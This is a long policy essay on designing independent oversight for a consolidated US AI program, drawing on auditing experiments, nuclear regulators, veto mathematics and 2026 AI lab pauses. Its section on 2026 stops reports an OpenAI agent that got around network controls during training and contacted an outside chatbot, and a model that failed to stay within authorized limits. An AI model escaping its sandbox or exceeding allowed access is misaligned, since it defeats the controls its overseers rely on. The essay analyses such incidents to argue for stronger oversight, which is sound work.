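The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required many of them to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory hired its own. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.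 In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected to be caught.

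The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate their effects. Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model, because a second person can measure the same chimney. But hiring auditors centrally would be easy to copy. Each signatory could pay into a fund, and someone outside the companies could assign the auditors. The accord's design would fail in a consolidated program, because there would be no company boards for the auditors to report to. They would probably report to the head of the program unless a law named someone else.

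### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October, is the closest thing the government has to an AI overseer today. Like the AEC, it was given two jobs. Its leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described them in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* as ensuring that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and putting the interests of the American people first.

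The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes the first meeting, on October 15. Michael took charge of a committee on reporting and response, which will design ways for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Ferguson took law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead the work on the accord. David Sacks, who has dismissed Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, leads the study of risks.

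According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter asks it to consider whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would be an improvement. The group must also report on the consequences of excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the plan would not last because it had no backing from Congress.

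The White House set up the group for 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, and the group had published no report by early December. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who could presumably decide how much of it to release. The report resembles the 1956 letter in this respect, and an unwelcome chapter could go unpublished without anyone acting in bad faith.

The arrangement also covers law enforcement. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and Ferguson, who runs the FTC, helps lead the Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a parallel group in the Justice Department that is the department's main contact with the Force. On request, prosecutors should notify this group when they seek to open an AI investigation and before seeking charges.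 The group also advises on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Large departments have good reasons to coordinate their cases, and there is no sign that anybody has blocked one. However, an investigation that embarrassed the leading American AI company would pass through people instructed to protect American leadership.

The Force is a temporary committee that coordinates policy, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed overseer. But if the government merged the labs, the Force would be a natural starting point, and officials who began by promoting the industry would then run it.

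### State audit laws

States have gone further than Washington in making oversight compulsory. Illinois requires safety audits, and new laws in California create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Combining the two rules would require developers to hire a qualified auditor rather than any friendly consultant. But if the developer chose the auditor, the auditor could still have the same motive to please its client as the Gujarat auditors had. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that also includes independent evaluation by third parties.

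None of the state laws would be likely to remain useful after consolidation. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, and courts have extended some of that protection to its contractors. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a California law on cleaning up a former nuclear and rocket test site near Los Angeles, because the law singled out work that was the federal government's responsibility and that Boeing was doing under contract. Contractors running a federal AI project could make a similar argument. A merger would therefore remove both the rivals and the state auditors, leaving only the checks that Congress chose to impose on the program.

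### What protects a checker, and what secrecy does to the protection

The checkers in these cases differ in who appoints them, who pays them and who hears from them:

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | Nobody | Its own customers and investors | Anyone it wants to tell |
| Reactor safeguards committee since 1957 | The agency it advises | The same agency | The agency and the public |
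| Pentagon test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Defense Department | The secretary and Congress, and the public in part |
| Inspector general of a large agency | The president, with the Senate's consent | The agency, from a separate budget line | The agency's head and Congress, and often the public |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |

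Fixed terms protect members of oversight bodies from dismissal less reliably than they used to. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. That year the Supreme Court also let several dismissals from other independent bodies take effect while the lawsuits continued. A president can also leave seats empty. From 2017 to 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who say they were punished for whistleblowing, had too few members to decide cases.

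Defenders of the president's power to remove officials reply that an overseer nobody can dismiss is accountable to nobody, and that voters have no way to correct its mistakes. This objection has some force when the overseer can stop a national program, but less when it can only publish.

Congress could keep the president from firing the overseer by placing the office in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, can be removed only by Congress. He serves a single 15-year term, so he has no reason to please anyone to win reappointment. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so an overseer with this protection probably could not also veto training runs. Congress might have to create two bodies, one to report problems and another to stop training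 runs.

Revoking an overseer's security clearance gets around any fixed term, because the overseer keeps the title but can no longer read the files. In 1954 the AEC revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired its main scientific advisory committee when, in 1949, it advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The revocation came one day before the clearance would have expired, and it ended his work as an adviser. Courts have mostly left clearance decisions to the executive branch. A law creating an AI overseer would need to let only a body outside the program revoke its members' clearances.

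Mandatory publication worked well for the reactor committee, and it is the cheapest of the remedies. It protects the members as well as the public, because nobody can pressure them to bury a report that the law requires them to release. It also lets everyone see if an overseer has stopped finding anything. But it doesn't guarantee that the committee will have the means to do its work. In May 2025 an executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum.

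The 1957 law exempted secret material, which was a small exception for civilian power plants but would be an enormous one for a secret AI program. Such exceptions can also grow. In early 2022 the Pentagon's test office began issuing its annual report in two versions, with some details about weapons' faults only in the version for officials and Congress. As a partial solution, the overseer could publish whether it objected to a model and disclose that officials had removed its reasons, much as METR did when Anthropic redacted its study. An adversary would learn little from this. But a program's leaders might argue that even an objection reveals a weakness, so the law would have to settle in advance whether the overseer could publish one.

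Reporting to Congress gets secret findings to people the program does not employ, but only if the reports arrive. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump to be credible and urgent, so by law it should have gone to Congress. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it after consulting the White House and the Justice Department. Congress learned of the complaint because Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed. Trump dismissed him the following April. An overseer should therefore send its reports directly to Congress at the same time as it sends them to the program.

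Legislators also have to read the checker's reports. The full 2002 estimate on Iraq, with its dissents about the aluminum tubes, was available to every senator in a secure room, but reportedly no more than six read it before they voted on the war. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, read it and thought the public version left out important doubts, but he could not tell voters what the secret version contained. A report on an AI model would be at least as technical, and few members of Congress have staff with both the clearance and the skill to judge it, so Congress would need a small technical office of its own.

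**Rewarding overseers for the faults they find** would give them something like a rival's motive. The Securities and Exchange Commission already does this for tips about financial fraud, paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. An AI program has no penalties to share, but it could pay a bonus for each serious flaw that a separate team confirmed, or make part of a red team's next budget depend on its record of finding flaws.

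The payments would need careful rules. If the program paid by the number of faults, testers would report many trivial ones. If it paid only for faults in finished models, a tester who noticed a fault during training might wait until the model was finished to report it. Staff who build the model should not be eligible, since they could profit from their own mistakes, but they could still raise concerns through an anonymous dissent process. Large bonuses would also attract exaggerated claims, as with the rival weapons laboratories, and someone would have to judge each one.

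When AI is developed openly, outsiders can help judge whether a reported flaw is real. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak, anyone can try it, and a company that denies the problem looks foolish. In a secret program, only people with clearances could confirm a flaw, and most of those with the right skills would work for the program. They would decide whether to pay someone for proving that they or their colleagues had made a mistake. Congress could give the decision to a cleared panel from outside the program, but that panel would be as hard to staff as Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

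## Whether the checker can stop the work

After a cleared panel confirms that a model has a serious flaw, someone still has to keep the program from using the model until engineers fix it. Rival companies have never had that power over each other. In 2025 Anthropic published a finding that GPT-4.1 would explain how to weaponize anthrax, but only OpenAI could decide whether to keep selling the model. A competitor's findings may drive customers away or prompt a regulator to act, which can be enough to get a product fixed. They have much less effect on a model that a company uses only in-house, because there are no customers to lose.

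An appointed overseer with a veto could hold such a model back. It would also sometimes block a sound one.

### One approval or two

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a general form of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two ways of organizing people who judge projects and sometimes get them wrong. In a polyarchy, a project that one person rejects can go to another, so it goes ahead if anyone approves. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves.

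If two screeners err independently and each pass 20% of bad projects and 80% of good ones, the results depend on how their decisions are combined. In a polyarchy, a project is stopped only if both reject it. Both reject a bad project 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36% of bad projects go ahead, along with 96% of good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs both approvals, so only 4% of bad projects go ahead (0.2 × 0.2), but only 64% of good ones do (0.8 × 0.8).

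Requiring both approvals therefore stops another 32 of every 100 bad projects and costs 32 of every 100 good ones. Let b be the share of projects that are bad, L the loss when a bad one goes ahead and G the gain from a good one. With these screeners, requiring both approvals is better when:

b × L > (1 − b) × G

If one project in ten is bad, the loss from a bad project has to be more than nine times the gain from a good one. Most consumer products don't meet that test, since a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives poor advice. A model that might escape its developer's control could easily meet it. A government could sensibly let many companies release ordinary products freely but require a second approval for steps that nobody can undo.

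Competing labs are a rough example of a polyarchy. If one lab decides that a new scale of training is too dangerous, the training still happens when another lab decides it is safe. Merging the labs leaves the program's leadership as the only screener. An overseer that can only advise doesn't add a second screener if the leaders ignore it, but giving the overseer a veto creates a hierarchy. In the example, merging two labs lowers the share of bad projects that go ahead from 36% to 20%, and adding a veto lowers it to 4%.

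| Who must approve | Bad projects that go ahead | Good projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | Over 99% |
| Either of two | 36% | 96% |
| A single screener | 20% | 80% |
| Both of two | 4% | 64% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | Under 0.1% | 33% |

A five-member board deciding by majority does well on both counts, which is a good reason to give a veto to a board instead of one official. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analyzed committees this way and asked how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given that each extra evaluation has a cost.

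A veto also loses force if the program can keep applying. If a board wrongly passes a bad model 20% of the time and judges each application independently, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three applications. Because one approval is enough, repeated applications turn the hierarchy back into a polyarchy. The board should refuse to hear an application again until the team has changed the model or produced new evidence.

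### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem among people with good intentions. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and cools the planet anyway.

In their model, N agents each estimate the value of some action to everyone, and each acts if its estimate is positive. An estimate is the true value, V*, plus a random error. The chance that somebody acts is:

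P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so F(−V*) is the chance that one agent's estimate is negative. Suppose a harmful action has a value of −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone mistakenly estimates a positive value about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and about 65% with six.

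The usual argument for having fewer labs is that each one adds another chance of disaster. The unilateralist's curse strengthens this argument, because the lab that goes ahead is the one that has underestimated the danger most. It is therefore little comfort that the average lab is careful.

Bostrom and colleagues think a rational agent should correct for this by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly. If true values are spread around zero about as widely as the errors, an agent with one counterpart should act only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and an agent with three only when it exceeds 1. Commercial rivals have a reason to do the opposite, because a company that waits may lose its market. The model assumes that everyone aims to serve the common good, so it probably understates the problem among competing labs.

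The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one party can block an action, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. With the numbers above, four overseers who each held a veto would block a worthwhile project about half the time. A government should therefore be careful about giving separate vetoes to a safety board, a cabinet department and several allies.

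*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critic's reply, cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support restraining people who act alone. This objection is strongest for disclosure. The commissioner who told Congress about the suppressed letter on the Fermi reactor acted against his colleagues, and the public was better off. For error checking, it makes sense to let any one person report a flaw but to require several to agree before a dangerous step goes ahead. Rival labs are good at reporting flaws, but they can't supply that agreement.

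### When the second approval adds nothing

These calculations assume that the screeners err independently. If two screeners each pass 20% of bad projects, and half of those approvals come from a shared blind spot, a hierarchy passes about 11% of bad projects instead of 4%. If their blind spots are identical, it passes 20%, and the veto makes no difference. Shared blind spots make a polyarchy slightly safer, because the second lab approves fewer of the bad projects that the first rejected. The stronger the evidence that models and testers fail alike, the weaker this argument for a veto.

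Requiring a second approval can also make the screeners careless. If the program's leaders relax because they expect the board to catch their mistakes, and start passing half of the bad projects, 10% of the bad projects go ahead. If the board also relaxes to the same degree because it trusts the leaders, 25% go ahead, which is more than one careful screener would let through.

### Five overseers with different powers

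Governments have given the overseers of nuclear plants and submarines very different powers:

| Overseer | What it can do | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Recommend changes, to which the energy secretary must reply | The energy secretary |
| Soviet nuclear regulator before 1986 | Inspect and object, with little means of enforcement | In practice, the bodies that built and ran the plants |
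| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refuse or suspend a license and order a shutdown | The commission, subject to the courts |
| Naval Reactors | Set and enforce the technical rules for the US Navy's reactors | Its director |
| SUBSAFE | Withhold certification from a submarine | The Navy's technical authorities, not the manager of the submarine program |

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

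Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license. Its founding law, as published by DNFSB (2016), directs it to provide "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations" to the energy secretary, who is the plants' "operator and regulator." The secretary must respond to a recommendation within 45 days of its publication and may reject all or part of it, according to the department's manual *Interface with the DNFSB*.

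The board can get results by persisting. In 2020 it recommended stronger nuclear safety rules, and the department accepted only part of the advice. The board revised and reaffirmed the recommendation in June 2021, and the secretary accepted it that September, according to a DOE notice. But by July 2026 the department had still not delivered everything promised in its plan for carrying out the recommendation, according to a letter to Congress from Patricia Lee, the board's only remaining member (Lee, 2026). The department had rejected an earlier recommendation on protecting workers at a South Carolina tritium plant, so the board asked for a yearly report on improvements instead, but the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

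A body that can only recommend depends heavily on seeing problems early, and in May 2018 the department tried to restrict what the board could see. Its order put some facilities off limits and told employees not to speak to the board until headquarters had told them what to say, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary who wrote the order, denied trying to keep the board from anything it needed. The department thought it could bar the board from facilities that posed no threat to the public, ExchangeMonitor reported. Managers also kept the board's inspectors out of some safety meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons.

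The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law. In December 2019 Congress changed the board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023). The department replaced the order in June 2020. Restoring the board's access had taken about two years, longer than many AI models stay in use.

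Board members used to be able to stay on after their terms ended until a successor took office, but the 2019 law that strengthened the board's access stopped this in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Joyce Connery's retirement in January 2025 left the board with two members, one short of a quorum, DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported. The acting chairman left when his term ended that October, leaving only Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the board would "essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice", The Spokesman-Review reported. The secretary could always reject the board's recommendations, but without a quorum the board would also lose the power to issue formal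 ones, which he had to answer.

In a letter of July 2026, Lee described the board's trouble in getting access as "the most significant in its history". In six months the department had explicitly refused eight requests, some of them for reports and meetings that the board's staff had had access to for years. The department's reasons included that documents were for internal use, that discussions came before any decision, and that the material went beyond the board's mission. As a result, the board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. Lee added that production at the plants was increasing at the same time.

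The board also stopped publishing many of its routine reports that month, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site in late November.

Lee also wrote that the department had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades, so an advisory body can be useful for a long time when the people it advises want its advice, although it cannot make them want it. Hastings-Woodhouse's board for an AI project would solve this problem with binding votes, but only if it had members to cast them. The law would have to state what happens when seats are empty. If the program could go ahead without a quorum, a president could abolish the veto by appointing nobody. If it could not, the president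 would have a strong reason to fill the seats, although perhaps with people who always vote yes.

### Licensing, and a license to look away

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, can stop the work it oversees, a power the weapons-plant board lacks. A company cannot run a commercial reactor without a license from the commission, and the commission can shut down a licensed reactor. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

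A regulator can also have a veto and not use it. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could check the lid of the reactor vessel for cracks. The commission let the plant run until mid-February instead. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the lid's steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's own inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs. An AI overseer would also have to weigh the certain cost of a shutdown against an accident that may never happen.

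Political pressure can have a similar effect. In August 2025 House Democrats wrote to the Energy Department about reports that a staff member it had lent to the commission had told the commission's leaders to "rubber stamp" reactor projects from the Energy and Defense Departments. They also alleged that department staff had helped push out senior people at the commission, according to Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). These allegations come from the opposition party and don't establish that anyone approved an unsafe reactor.

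### Technical authority in the Navy

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The board that investigated the accident looked for organizations that handled dangerous technology well and described two in the US Navy.

Naval Reactors is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from the design of a reactor to its disposal. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most officials who might pressure him to move faster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired that its managers were expected to seek out minority opinions and, if nobody offered one, to examine the question critically themselves. The organization's reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident.

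The Navy started SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The program covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and the systems that let it surface after flooding. Builders must document that each part meets the requirements. The manager responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement alone, and separate staff check compliance. Since then the Navy has lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

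The Columbia accident board wanted NASA to set up a technical authority that would own the safety requirements and have to approve any waiver, with money from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also found that during the shuttle's last flight, engineers worried about the foam had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally NASA would have had to show that it was safe. Much of what a veto changes is this burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, a program goes ahead if its overseer can only advise, but is held back if it needs the overseer's approval.

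Neither Navy organization is an outsider. Naval Reactors judges the safety of reactors it develops, and Congress abolished a similar arrangement for civilian power. The Navy's arrangement has probably worked because a serious accident could end its use of nuclear power, so the people who build the reactors have as much to lose from an error as anyone. An AI program could copy the rule that managers with a deadline may not waive safety requirements, but it would be harder to give its builders the same motive to avoid errors, particularly if the program's leaders thought that losing a race was as bad as an accident.

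### The Soviet regulator before Chernobyl

During tests in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, engineers found that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut the reactor down, could briefly raise the power in part of the core. Chernobyl had the same type of reactor. The designers told other plants about the flaw and planned changes, but nobody had made them at Chernobyl by the night of the explosion in April 1986. Pressing the emergency shutdown button that night probably helped to set off the explosion.

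In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, mostly blamed the operators. Its 1992 report gave more weight to the reactor's design and the system around it, including a regulator that lacked the independence and effective power to make the industry correct known faults. On paper, the Soviet Union had a check in its official nuclear supervision body, which had inspectors and rules. But the country had no independent operators who could choose a different reactor, no free press and no public that could read the 1983 results, so nothing made up for the weak regulator. A secret AI program with a weak overseer would be in a similar position, although Congress and the courts would still exist.

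### Who ordered the AI stops of 2026

AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, but in February Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is understandable for one company, but if several labs are about equally advanced and all follow this rule, none will pause, because none has a significant lead.

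The attack on Hugging Face changed the companies' behavior more than their policies. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of that kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

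On September 20 one of OpenAI's agents got around network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume only when confident in its added safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

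These decisions count against the claim that competing companies can never stop. OpenAI gave up a planned release that it could have sold. However, no outside body ordered any of the stops in these accounts. Each company chose what to pause and for how long. OpenAI was soon working with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the September problems were over.

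It is unclear how much rivals contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acted on its own tests, and competitors had not exposed the earlier incidents. But Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for slower development on September 12, and Altman had agreed, which would have made it easier for OpenAI to stop without seeming to fail. Pressure from investigators, legislators and possible customers may have influenced the decision as much as rivals did. A consolidated program would face no domestic competitor when it paused, but it might also face less outside pressure, especially if the public never learned of an incident.

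Outside bodies have stopped AI products before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. The European Union's AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model on the European market or withdraw it. But both powers mainly concern what people in Europe can use, and neither was designed to stop an American company from training a model or running it in-house, where the trouble in 2026 began.

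### A veto in a race with another country

A domestic veto does not bind a foreign program. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, six independent developers with a 16% chance each of wrongly going ahead have a combined chance of about 65%. If mergers reduced them to one American and one Chinese program, the combined chance would fall to 29%. An equally skilled American overseer with a veto would cut the American program's own chance to about 2.5%, but the combined chance only to 18%, because the Chinese program's chance would still be 16%. The veto would remove more than a third of the remaining danger, but its opponents could correctly object that most of what was left came from abroad.

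Opponents would also argue that a stop gives the other country time to get ahead. They would seldom need to repeal the veto, since there are easier ways to weaken it:

- **Exemptions.** At Pantex, the Energy Department approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two facilities, and then refused to let the safety board see the technical reviews behind them, Lee reported.
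- **Deadlines.** In May 2025 an executive order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. An AI board might get a few weeks, and a law that treated silence as approval would let a program win by overwhelming it with paperwork.
- **Definitions.** If the board's approval is necessary only above a certain amount of computing power, the program can train just below it, or call a large run an experiment.

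A harder problem is that honest board members may change their minds about what is safe enough. A member who believes that China will soon build a dangerous model anyway may conclude that blocking an American one prevents little harm, and vote for a risk she would otherwise refuse. She might be right in a particular case. But members could make the same argument at every checkpoint, so a board that accepts it once needs a reason not to accept it every time. Writing the thresholds down in advance would help, because the board would then have to admit publicly, or at least to Congress, that it was lowering them.

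*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives a partial answer. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that preventing hostile states from dominating through AI should be a key priority, but argues that the project's leaders must remain able to abandon rapid development, because a powerful, uncontrolled system would be dangerous whichever country built it. She also proposes a separate team to develop ways of verifying compliance with an international agreement to limit AI, possibly including controls in the chips themselves. If each country could check that the other had stopped, the board could order a pause without assuming the other side would use it to get ahead. Nobody has yet shown that such verification would work well enough.

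If pooling the companies' computing power brought AI forward by about a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a board could also block or delay models for up to a year in total without making the program later than the separate companies would have been. Congress could reserve part of that year for safety when it created the program. Without such a rule, officials would probably treat the whole year as an advantage to keep and each week of delay as a loss.

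Work begun out of fear of a rival can also continue after the rival is defeated. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding, according to Bostrom and colleagues, that he had overestimated the German threat. The project continued without him, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Its scientists could object or resign, but none of them could stop the work.
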